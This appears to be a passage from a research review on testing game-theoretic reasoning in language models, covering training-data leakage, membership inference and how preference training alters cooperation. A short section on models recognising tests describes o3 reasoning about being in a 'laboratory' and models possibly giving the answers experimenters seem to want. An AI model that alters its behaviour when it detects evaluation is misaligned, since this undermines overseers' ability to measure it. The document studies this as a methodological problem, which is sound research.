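Gao and colleagues suspected that memory explained why the models appeared to reason more deeply in the beauty contest than in the 11–20 game. In August 2024 they asked each model 100 times to reproduce the instructions of each game. The models succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of attempts for the beauty contest but almost never for the 11–20 game, where the best model, Claude 3 Sonnet, succeeded in about 3 per cent.

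Recall would produce this pattern, but the two games differ in more than how well known they are. Each further step of reasoning gives up a guaranteed shekel in the 11–20 game but nothing in the beauty contest. The models' written reasons also suggest other causes. Claude 3 Opus chose high numbers to be fair to the other player. Both Claude 3 models sometimes misread the rules as giving the bonus to the player who asked for one shekel more, which makes 20 an attractive request. GPT-3.5 often asked for 12, 15 or 16 because it mistook them for the highest amounts that guaranteed a profit. Those requests count as eight, five and four steps of reasoning, respectively, even though they came from a misunderstanding. Some of the low scores may also come from misread rules or a concern for fairness.

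Gao and colleagues also tried two variants from the original experiments. In one, a request for 20 also wins the bonus against a request for 11. In the other, every request below 20 costs the same three shekels, so reasoning further and asking for less costs nothing extra. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus chose as before in both. GPT-4 had explained its request for 19 by an aversion to losses, yet it did not go lower when the loss was fixed. People's choices hardly changed in that variant either, so GPT-4's behaviour is not itself a sign of poor reasoning. But loss aversion cannot fully explain its choice, and the reasons about fairness may also be incomplete.

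Gao and colleagues provided the most direct evidence about memory by supplying the missing text themselves. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could look up Arad and Rubinstein's paper, their choices moved closer to the students' but remained measurably different. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on 108 examples that matched the students' choices, with reasons reconstructed from the paper. After this training, they could not statistically distinguish its distribution of choices from the students'. An experimenter who did not know about the training would have measured a human depth of reasoning in the model. Examples in the prompt had a similar effect, since the models mostly gave answers close to the examples they saw.

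The 11–20 game is probably no longer obscure enough to serve as a control. In *General Social Agents* (2025), Manning and Horton reprint the human results for all three versions. Gao and colleagues published their paper in PNAS the same year and warned that their findings could change as soon as a model memorised the game or the paper itself. A model trained in 2026 may therefore be more familiar with the game than the models of early 2024 were.

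### The dispute over the naming game

Recitation is a demanding test because a model can know a game well without being able to reproduce any particular set of instructions. A researcher can instead describe a game and ask whether the model recognises it. A 2025 dispute about populations of language models centred on this simpler question.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) reported in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* that populations of language models develop shared conventions without central direction. The experiments used the naming game, in which a program repeatedly pairs agents at random and asks both to pick a name from a list. Each agent gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they differ. The agents see their own recent history but nothing about the rest of the population. Populations of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude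 3.5 all settled on a common name.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents might be reproducing material about such games from their training text. They gave a description of the game to 14 models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several small open models, and asked each model ten times whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the whole game would converge on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that convergence was partly built into the program, which cut an agent's list of names down to the matching one after each success.

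Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the agents would behave the same way whether they were adapting to each other as people do or reproducing behaviour described in their training text. In their view, hiding the game behind odd symbols would not help, because a model could still recognise the structure. The problem is milder with human subjects. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students reached equilibrium more often than others. An experimenter can recruit people who have never studied game theory, as Arad and Rubinstein did, but nobody can obtain a version of a closed model that was trained without text about it.

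Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They had chosen the naming game partly because it gives a model no answer to remember, since all the names are equally good and theory favours none of them. They repeated Barrie and Törnberg's questions but replaced the last one, about how the game would end, with one about the number of opponents. In five runs per model, every model answered that it was playing against a single opponent. Most of the literature on naming games concerns large populations, so the researchers took this as a sign that the models were not drawing on it. They also pointed out that rigidly following the advice to repeat a successful name would prevent agreement, since different pairs would settle on different names.

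Their best evidence comes from populations that switched names after agreeing on one. A small group of agents that always used a different name could overturn an established convention. Some populations of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned a shared name even without such a group and moved to one that the model favoured. Agents following a remembered script for reaching consensus and keeping it would not have switched in either case.

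These results rule out a memorised outcome, but the models could still have memorised a rule. The original naming game was a computer simulation in which agents reached agreement by following a few fixed instructions, without reasoning about each other. A language model that had learned from its training text to match whatever has worked recently could do the same, and a stubborn minority could get it to switch. The answer about a single opponent is also weak evidence, because the prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2. Ashery and colleagues have good reason to say that the conventions arose from interaction, but the conventions reveal very little about depth of reasoning, because agents with no such depth would also converge.

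The reply also points out that a model may recognise a game and still decide its move from the rules in the prompt, which matters for every test of recognition. Barrie and Törnberg showed that the models had the knowledge when asked about it, but did not test whether it affected play. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that this is hard to settle. They mention informal trials from early 2024 with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Most models said that they had based their choices on the published literature. That is closer to evidence that the knowledge affects play, though a model's account of its own choice can be wrong, as GPT-4's remark about losses shows.

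To show that knowledge caused a move, a researcher has to vary the knowledge or its relevance and see whether the move changes. Gao and colleagues did this by adding the original paper. Outsiders can't remove a paper from a closed model, so they usually have to change the game instead.

### Looking for traces in a model's explanations

Researchers can also look for signs of recall in what a model writes while it plays. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) combined this with recognition questions. They had 15 models play an experimental asset market that Cars Hommes and others published in 2008. In each market, six agents predict an asset's price for 50 rounds. Higher predictions raise the price, so optimism can feed a bubble even though the asset's dividends justify a price of only 60. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment produced bubbles.

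Each agent had to justify every prediction, and Saxena and colleagues searched these justifications for about 30 telltale terms, such as the names of the original authors, "learning-to-forecast" and "previous experiments". They also gave each model the instructions and asked it five times which experiment they came from, what its main result was and how high the bubble rose.

| Model | Telltale terms while playing | Names the experiment when asked | Knows the main result |
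|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | Yes |
| The other ten models | No | No | No |

No model correctly stated the height of the bubble. The search of the justifications missed three of the five models that showed knowledge of the experiment when asked. A model can use a study without mentioning it, and the justification may leave out most of the model's reasoning. The search can also produce false alarms, since words like "human" and "documented" have many uses unrelated to the study. It works best as a supplement to direct questions. A justification that cites the original authors is good evidence that the model recalled the study while writing it, and an answer to a separate question cannot provide that evidence.

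Saxena and colleagues argue that leaked knowledge did not drive the results, because no model reproduced the human data exactly. This argument addresses recall of the human data but not recall of the game's solution. When Gemini 3 Flash played against copies of itself, it predicted exactly 60 in every round. This is the textbook solution, which a model could either remember or calculate by dividing the dividend of 3 by the interest rate of 5 per cent.

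Another trial gives better evidence that Gemini 3 Flash was not just repeating the solution. The researchers put it in a market with five agents running Qwen3-14B, a small model that reliably creates bubbles. Gemini 3 Flash began at 60, then predicted what the other agents would predict and followed the trend. It earned an average of 536 points per round, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents. Its justifications sometimes referred to the market's pricing equation, which its instructions did not include. It had probably recalled how the experiment worked and used this knowledge to reason about its opponents. Because a model can use both recall and strategic reasoning in the same move, evidence of one does not rule out the other.

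### Recognising the original wording

Models often fail to recite a text for reasons unrelated to memory. Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, note that chat models increasingly refuse to reproduce copyrighted passages, and that companies keep making such passages harder to extract. Their method uses multiple-choice questions instead. The researcher takes a passage from a text suspected of being in the training data, has another model write three paraphrases, and asks the model under test which of the four versions is the original. Since models tend to favour certain answer positions, the researcher repeats the question in all 24 possible orders, then compares the model's accuracy with its accuracy on texts that appeared after its training ended.

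Duarte and colleagues tried this on 165 books, using about 34 passages from each on average. ChatGPT picked the original for nearly 80 per cent of the passages from *The Hobbit*. On models that return only text, the method detected suspect books with an average accuracy of 72 per cent. Human volunteers did poorly on both old and new books, so the original passages were not simply easy to spot.

The method needs more text than a game usually provides. A novel supplies dozens of passages, but the instructions of the 11–20 game fit in one paragraph, and asking about that paragraph in 24 different orders does not amount to 24 independent tests. A researcher could add passages from the rest of Arad and Rubinstein's article, but that would test whether the model had read the article, not whether it knew the game. The comparison texts are also a problem because they have to be newer than the model's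 training data, and a new article may differ from an old one in style and vocabulary as well as in familiarity.

### Membership inference

DE-COP is a membership inference method, which means it tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. Most such methods use the probabilities the model assigns to the text. Pretraining raises the probabilities of the texts a model is trained on, so an unusually predictable text may have been among them. To test a text this way, the researcher needs the model's probability for every token in it. An interface that gives probabilities only for the tokens the model generates is not enough.

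*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful evaluation of these methods so far. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers released all the training data, so it was possible to check which texts the data contained. The texts inside and outside the training data were matched for vocabulary, and where possible for date and quality. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside, which is 0.5 for guessing at random and 1 for a perfect method.

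| Method | What the researcher needs | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability adjusted for how well the text compresses (Zlib) | Probability of each token in the text | 0.68 |
| Plain probability (perplexity) | Probability of each token in the text | 0.65 |
| Similarity of repeated answers | Many answers to the same prompt | 0.52 |
| Completing a passage from its beginning | Text only | 0.49 |
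| Picking the original in a quiz | Text only | 0.49 |

The best of the 18 methods reached 0.68, and the two that an outsider could most easily use with a closed model did no better than chance. One of these was a quiz similar to DE-COP, but Shi and colleagues did not test DE-COP itself. These results are consistent with the success with *The Hobbit*, because a bestseller appears online in many copies and quotations, while the texts in this evaluation mostly occurred between one and nine times in the training data. The rules of the beauty contest are more like the bestseller in this respect, and an obscure variant from a single paper is more like the evaluation texts.

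Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect. The stronger methods averaged 0.86 on three sets drawn from purpose-built mathematics datasets, compared with 0.59 on everything else. Ordinary web pages about mathematics were as hard to detect as other text. A collection of game theory exercises in a fixed format might be similarly easy to detect as the curated problems, but a researcher would still need token probabilities to find out.

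Shi and colleagues also repeated the tests without matching the texts. Some AUC values rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42, with no consistent pattern. Economists would face the same difficulty if they compared the instructions of a famous experiment with newly written ones, because the texts would differ in age and style, and a method may respond to those differences instead of to membership.

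For canonical games, checking whether a particular text was in the training data may also be the wrong test. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that natural language contains so much repetition that a text outside the training data can overlap heavily with texts inside it. A model that was never trained on Nagel's article could still have been trained on many lecture notes that report her results, so an experimenter who proved the article was absent would learn almost nothing about whether the model was recalling them.

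### When the game entered during reinforcement learning

A game can also enter a model's training after pretraining, as a problem in reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The usual methods of detecting contamination then lose the signal they rely on. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning raise the probability of particular texts. Reinforcement learning rewards any route to the correct answer, so the wording of the problem need not become more predictable.

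Tao and colleagues looked for a different trace of training, which is that a model trained on a problem often narrows to one way of solving it. In their method, Self-Critique, the researcher asks the model for a solution, shows it that solution and asks for a different one. The researcher then calculates the entropy at each token of both answers, which measures how uncertain the model was about what to write next. If the entropy patterns are very similar, the model is probably still following an approach it learned in training. The team tested this on small open models that they had deliberately trained on some of the test problems. Existing methods performed close to chance, and Self-Critique improved the AUC by up to 30 per cent.

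Self-Critique did not do as well on a model that others had trained. When Shi and colleagues applied it to OLMo 2's data from preference training and reinforcement learning, it averaged 0.47, slightly worse than chance. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) also found signals in a model's output unreliable after reinforcement learning, and used the model's internal representations instead, which outsiders can examine only if they have the weights. Even Self-Critique needs the model's full probability distribution at every token. For a closed model that returns only text, none of these methods can show whether a particular game was among the training problems.

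Outsiders who test whether a model has seen a game can learn much more from a positive result than from a negative one. A model that recites the game's instructions or names the paper they come from has almost certainly seen the game in training. Even if every test is negative, the model may still have read a paraphrase of the solution or been trained on the game with reinforcement learning.

### What is known about chess

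Chess is a rare case in which a company has described some of the relevant training data. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023, continues a text instead of answering in a chat. It can play chess by continuing the record of a game in standard notation, and the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated its strength at about 1,750 on the Elo rating scale, the level of a decent club player. OpenAI's chat models of the time played far worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in the same notation, but only those between players rated 1,800 or higher.

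The remark concerns GPT-4, so it is only a plausible guess that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from the same games. If it did, it must have learned something general about which moves strong players make, not just how to repeat those games, because most chess games reach a position that nobody has recorded before. Learning this does not require looking ahead or considering the opponent's plans, so good play is weak evidence of strategic depth.

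GPT-4 had chess games in its pretraining data but still played poorly as a chat model. Later training may have weakened the ability, or a conversation may be a poor way to bring it out. An experimenter who tested only the chat version would have underestimated what the model had learned from its training text. The same could happen with a matrix game when the prompt looks nothing like the training text that describes the game.

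### Recognising a test

A model can also detect that it is in an experiment without identifying which one. Many prompts make this easy because they combine Player 1 and Player 2, points, a fixed number of rounds and a strict answer format, which rarely occur together outside a laboratory or an exam.

Saxena and colleagues' search found a clear example in o3, whose 1,800 justifications used the word "laboratory" 311 times, although nobody had asked the model whether it was in an experiment. According to the researchers, o3 used the word when considering how to maximise its earnings, and did not try to imitate human subjects. It seems to have treated the laboratory setting as a fact about the game. This is reasonable, but it changes what the experiment measures, because a player who expects the other participants to be experimental subjects, or copies of the same program, may choose differently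 from one who expects to meet traders in a real market.

Recognition could also lead a model to give the answer the experimenter seems to want. Gao and colleagues suspected this because their models' choices closely followed the examples in the prompt. They compared it to demand effects, in which human subjects guess the purpose of a study and try to comply. The expected answer may be the equilibrium in a textbook game, or one that reflects two or three steps of reasoning in a study that uses models as stand-ins for people.

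Only large, recent models in the study could name the asset market experiment, and the small models showed no sign of knowing it. If this holds for other games, recognition will be most common in the models whose depth of reasoning researchers most want to measure. Researchers could partly check for recognition by asking the model afterwards what it thought the situation was. They should ask in a separate session, because the question could change how the model plays the next round.

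## Preference training and cooperative or cautious play

Raters in preference training may favor answers that are considerate, careful or consistent with a textbook. A model that learns any of these preferences from ordinary conversations can also apply it in a game. Each preference moves a depth score in a different direction.

### The training objective

Before preference training, a model gives each possible answer *y* to a prompt with some probability π₀(*y*). In RLHF, the preference model gives each answer a reward *r*(*y*), and training looks for new probabilities π that maximise

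Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln[π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new model matches the earlier one and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets the price of moving. Without this penalty, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. DPO aims at the same optimum. That optimum, which Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use to explain their results, is

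π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

When a model has two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of one over the other by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. Suppose a model cooperates in half of its games before training, and the preference model gives the cooperative answer a reward 2β higher than the alternative. Training raises the odds of cooperation from 1 to about 7.4, so the model cooperates in 88 per cent of games. With a difference of 4β, it cooperates in 98 per cent.

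Preference training can make a model more cooperative in games even if raters never judged a game. The preference model scores any text, so if raters preferred compromise in advice about flatmates, an answer that proposes mutual benefit in a Prisoner's Dilemma may also earn a higher reward. An experimenter who observes 88 per cent cooperation cannot infer that the reward favoured cooperation, because a model that cooperated that often before preference training would show the same rate afterwards if the preference model scored both moves equally.

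### Which way the score moves

The table shows how three preferences would change a depth score. "Cautious" here means choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. The Stag Hunt is the version in which joint cooperation has a payoff of 8 and the estimator classifies the safe action as deep.

| Answers that training favours | Prisoner's Dilemma | 11–20 game | Beauty contest | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
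| Fair or considerate | Lower | Lower | Little change | Lower |
| Cautious | Higher | Lower | Little change | Higher |
| Textbook | Higher | Slightly higher | Higher without limit | Unclear, since there are two equilibria |

A considerate player cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the usual estimator can only classify that cooperation as shallow play or noise, as the example with θ showed. In the 11–20 game, a player who wants to leave the bonus to the other player asks for a high amount, and so does a player who wants the largest guaranteed sum. In the high-payoff Stag Hunt, the estimator classifies cooperation as deep play, so the first two entries in the last column would swap.

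Preference training can also narrow the spread of a model's choices. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF significantly reduced the variety of a model's outputs. Under the formula, this happens if raters favour typical answers, so that the reward rises with ln π₀. The optimal policy then raises each original probability to a power above one and rescales. This can change a model's measured score without changing its reasoning. If the power is two, a model that defected in 80 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas now defects in 94 per cent, and its τ, calculated with a large γ, rises from 0.92 to 2.14. A model that cooperated in 80 per cent now cooperates in 94 per cent, but its τ was already at the minimum and stays there. Squaring the shares of the requests made by Arad and Rubinstein's students, then rescaling, raises the combined share of 17 and 18 from 62 to 87 per cent and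 lowers the average depth from 2.9 steps to 2.5.

### Predicting people before and after training

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of open-weight models from 23 families. Each pair consisted of a base model and an "aligned" model from the same provider, typically one that had gone through both SFT and preference training. They tested how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In 1,788 of these decisions, people accepted or rejected a division of a shrinking sum of money. In 3,180, they decided whether to believe a seller who might be lying about quality, and in 1,182 they responded to a price. The other 3,900 came from ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

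For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history up to that point and recorded the probabilities of the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject". They correlated these probabilities with what people had done, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They excluded a pair of models from a type of game if either model put less than 80 per cent of its probability on the permitted answers, or if neither reached a correlation of 0.3.

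| Human decisions | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The format of the prompt does not explain the result. Base models still won by about five to one whether both models received plain text or the chat format that only the aligned model had learned. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten wordings, including one that asked the model to predict a human's behavior. The 235 multi-round comparisons are not fully independent, since 97 of them come from the Qwen family, but base models won the majority in each of the seven largest families.

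The result reversed in the one-shot games, which covered 2,416 computer-generated payoff tables with two actions per player and about 93,000 human decisions. Aligned models won by 4.1 to 1 overall and led in all 12 types of game. The same reversal appears within the multi-round games. In bargaining, aligned models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round, before there was any history, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. General damage from training would not produce this pattern, because it should hurt the aligned models everywhere.

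Shapira and colleagues also compared predictions in the one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium. The average correlation was 0.41 for aligned models and 0.28 for base models. They call this a normative bias, meaning that training shifts a model from what people do towards what people are supposed to do. But people's own choices in these games correlated with equilibrium at 0.62, so the aligned models had moved towards human behaviour as well as towards theory. The aligned models may have learned to favour textbook answers, or they may simply process payoff tables more accurately, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

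The study measures how well models predict human decisions, not how they play. Adding 20 percentage points to a model's predicted chance of acceptance at every decision would leave its correlation unchanged, so a higher score for the base model doesn't show which model would cooperate more. Knowing a game's equilibrium doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of human behavior either, as Nagel's beauty contest showed. The histories in the prompts also came from human choices, whereas a model that plays a whole game has to respond to a history shaped by its own choices.

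### Cooperation at three stages of training

*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) measured play directly and separated SFT from the training that follows it. The study tested three versions of each of seven families of small open-weight models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters: the base model, the model after SFT, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. These 21 versions played seven games under 84 payoff settings. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40.

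A longer visible history made the trained models less cooperative. Across the six games with two actions, going from two visible rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 after SFT and 10.9 after preference or reward training. Cooperation fell in every trained checkpoint in the main comparison but rose slightly in five of the seven base models. Most of the difference from base models appeared after SFT, and the confidence interval for the further 2.8-point drop after later training included zero, so this is weak evidence about preference training itself.

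Cooperation levels differed much more. The table gives averages over the payoff settings with 40 visible rounds, for the five games in which all players have the same role.

| Game | Base (%) | After SFT (%) | After preference or reward training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: pay into a shared pot | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Common pool: hold back from a shared resource | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| Donation: pay a cost to benefit the others | 54 | 14 | 10 |
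| Volunteer: one person's effort is enough for all | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Assurance: join a project that needs enough members | 87 | 76 | 78 |

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) is one source of the common view that RLHF makes models nicer. It tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all since replaced by newer models, in 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than the literature reports for people, especially with opponents that defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated, which is hard to square with the view that RLHF makes models nicer.

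The experiment did not include base models, so it cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. Llama 2 and Llama 3 had both gone through preference training, but they behaved in opposite ways. The opponents also cooperated at random with a fixed probability, whatever the model did. Cooperating could not make them more likely to cooperate later, so the best response was to defect in every round. Llama 3 looked the least nice and came closest to this best response. When its opponent always cooperated, though, it cooperated almost all the time and gave up two points per round.

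Fontana and colleagues also found that the amount of visible history mattered, but in the other direction. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 soon learned to defect when it could see ten rounds. When it could see the whole game, it drifted back to cooperating, and it cooperated fully after the fiftieth round. The researchers suspected that this came from a built-in preference for positive words combined with difficulty using long prompts. They then chose the ten-round window because it produced the defection they expected, and this choice shaped the baseline they reported.

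The measured effect of preference training can also depend on the number of rounds. In *CoopShift*'s public goods game, the preference- or reward-trained models contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the SFT models when the prompt described a single decision, but 0.8 points less often in repeated play with a long history. In the volunteer game, the difference went from 2.7 points more to 7.3 points less, and it moved in that direction in all seven model families. A researcher could therefore conclude that later training had made these models more generous or less generous, depending on whether the test used single decisions or repeated play.

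### Were the base models guessing?

A player who flips a coin cooperates half of the time, so cooperation could have fallen from base to SFT partly because the base models were guessing and the SFT models were choosing. In the donation game, the base models cooperated in 54, 53, 54 and 54 per cent of decisions at the four payoff settings, which fits this explanation. But this is a weak test, because the settings changed how much others gained from a donation and not how much the donor gave up, so a selfish player would have had no reason to respond to them either.

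The public goods game is a better test. The private cost of contributing one unit tripled from 0.2 in the most favourable setting to 0.6 in the least, but the base models' contribution rate fell only from 60 to 57 per cent. The rate for models after SFT fell from 43 to 34 per cent. In the assurance game, joining pays more than the safe option only if the project's chance of success exceeds 71 per cent at the highest reward, or 95 per cent at the lowest. The base models joined 87 per cent of the time at both reward levels, while the rate for models with preference or reward training fell from 85 to 76 per cent.

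Payoffs had little influence on the base models in these games, but the models were not choosing at random, which would have given about 50 per cent everywhere instead of a range from 54 to 87. The wording of the options may have favoured one of them. Base models are also good at continuing patterns, so they may have followed the pattern of earlier moves, which accumulate in the prompt when copies of a model play each other. The volunteer game was an exception, because the base models' cooperation fell by about ten points as the cost of volunteering rose, as much as it did after SFT.

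Liu and colleagues did not compute depth scores, and the estimator described earlier is meant for single games, so applying it to their results is only illustrative. With a large γ, the donation results would give the base models a τ of zero, the SFT models 1.3 and the preference- or reward-trained models 1.6. That increase could reflect better reading of the payoffs, a learned habit of defecting, or both. In the Traveler's Dilemma, both groups of trained models would score lower than the base models. Two players each claim an amount, and the lower claimant earns a bonus, so each further step of reasoning suggests claiming one unit less, until both reach the minimum. On a scale from the lowest permitted claim (0) to the highest (100), the base models averaged 40, the SFT models 67 and the preference- or reward-trained models 62.

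A separate test suggests that part of the trained models' response to history is habit. The researchers told SFT models and preference- or reward-trained models that they were in the last round of a public goods game. Keeping one's money then always pays more, whatever happened before. Seeing records of earlier rounds still lowered contributions, by an average of 16 points in the SFT models and 12 in the others, though the effect varied widely between model families. A player who cared only about its own payoff would have ignored the records. People often respond to earlier rounds out of a sense of fairness, so the models may have picked up the reaction from human text or from demonstrations of good answers.

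### Differences that look like character

Researchers who compare models from several companies often describe the differences as character. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which models played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against each other and against classic strategies such as tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. After each phase, the more successful players increased in number. The researchers varied the probability that a match would end after each round and stated it in the prompt.

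| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated (%) | GPT-4o mini cooperated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85 | 88 |
| 25% | 77 | 87 |
| 75% | 2 | 96 |

Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute "strategic fingerprints" to the models. They describe Google's models as ruthless and adaptable, OpenAI's as trusting, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which played in one tournament, as the most forgiving. All of these models are now outdated, and the researchers ran each tournament only once.

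They argue that memorised strategies would have been of little use, because the matches had uncertain lengths and included random players and other language models. But a model can also memorise a rule about uncertain lengths. With their payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. That chance was 90, 75 and 25 per cent in the three conditions, and Gemini stopped cooperating only at 25 per cent, as the rule predicts. The figures would have been the same whether Gemini worked this out or had read that cooperation needs a long future. GPT-4o mini's 96 per cent cooperation rate is also less striking than it looks. When matches average 1.3 rounds, about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, so a player that opens by cooperating will have a high rate even if it retaliates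 afterwards.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used simulated nuclear crises instead of matrix games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

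In the nine games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every match against another model. In the 12 games with a deadline, it won six of its eight matches against other models, and its median peak on the escalation scale, which ends at 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. Claude won all six of its matches against other models without a deadline but only two of six with one. If restraint is part of GPT-5.2's character, it depended heavily on the scenario. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

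GPT-5.2 played passively even though it could anticipate its opponents. In the open-ended games, its predictions of the opponent's next action were off by 97 points on average, compared with 85 for Claude and 149 for Gemini, although it tended to expect too much restraint. An experimenter who scored only its moves in these games would have called the model naive. Payne suggests that RLHF taught it to avoid escalation until pressure passes some threshold, but says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

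Some of the character attributed to Gemini may also have come from the prompts. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, but the prompts gave each leader a personality and described one of the two as unpredictable. One of the remarks Payne quotes to illustrate Gemini's approach came, according to its footnote, from Claude playing the unpredictable leader in a game against itself.

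*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, covering 25 models and 38 games. Scores for strategic depth ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, while cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Applied to these cooperation rates, the estimator for the Prisoner's Dilemma would give GPT-5 Nano a τ of 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 a τ of zero or an arbitrary number, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differ little in the games that Affonso uses to measure depth.

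All the games are canonical, so the similarity between models' depth scores could come from shared training data. One of the five depth games is also faulty. Affonso's version of the 11–20 game pays both players if their requests add up to 20 or less, which cannot happen because the lowest allowed request is 11. Otherwise, it pays only the player with the lower request. The paper gives 15 as the equilibrium, but a player who expects the other to request 15 does better by requesting 14, and this undercutting continues down to 11.

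The cooperation rates are not all comparable either. The 16 mostly smaller models played each other as well as fixed strategies, but the nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, once per combination. A model that reciprocates cooperates more when its opponents do. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds after the opponent had cooperated and in 4.5 per cent after it had defected. At these rates, it would cooperate about 71 per cent of the time against opponents that cooperate in three-quarters of rounds, and about 40 per cent, roughly the small Claude Haiku models' score, against opponents that cooperate in two-fifths. The 30-point gap between Anthropic's small and large models, which Affonso attributes to training or capacity, could therefore come largely from the difference in opponents.

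The changes among the smaller models are more convincing because these models faced the same kinds of opponents. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 39 per cent in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 per cent in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 29 per cent in Gemini 2.5 and 57 per cent in Gemini 3. Google's models had earlier cooperated less than OpenAI's, but by Gemini 3 and GPT-5 they cooperated more. Preference training may explain both trends, but the GPT-5 models also had more reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which can make a model more likely to defect for other reasons.

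Two of the models appear in both benchmarks, and both cooperated much less in Affonso's games. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 87 to 96 per cent of moves in the tournaments with Payne and Alloui-Cros's classic strategies and in 50 per cent in Affonso's games. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 77 to 85 per cent of moves in the two longer tournaments and in 29 per cent in Affonso's games. GPT-4o mini was the more cooperative model in both benchmarks, but the percentages depend on the benchmark as well as the model.

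### Telling character, reasoning and training apart

Changing the opponent can help distinguish a model's character from its reasoning. Suppose a researcher tells a model exactly how its opponent will play in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The best response is to defect every time against a player that moves at random, but to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth against tit for tat. A model with a habit of kindness would cooperate with both opponents, and a model that had only memorised "defect" would defect against both. A model that reasoned about its opponent would play the two games differently, and would switch to defection in the last round against tit for tat.

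Some of Affonso's results come close to this test. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round and in none in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of games in the final round. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not have applied end-of-game reasoning. Gemini's switch looks like calculation, though defection in a known last round is also a standard textbook result. A more informative test would check whether the switch moves when the announced length changes and disappears when the prompt gives no length.

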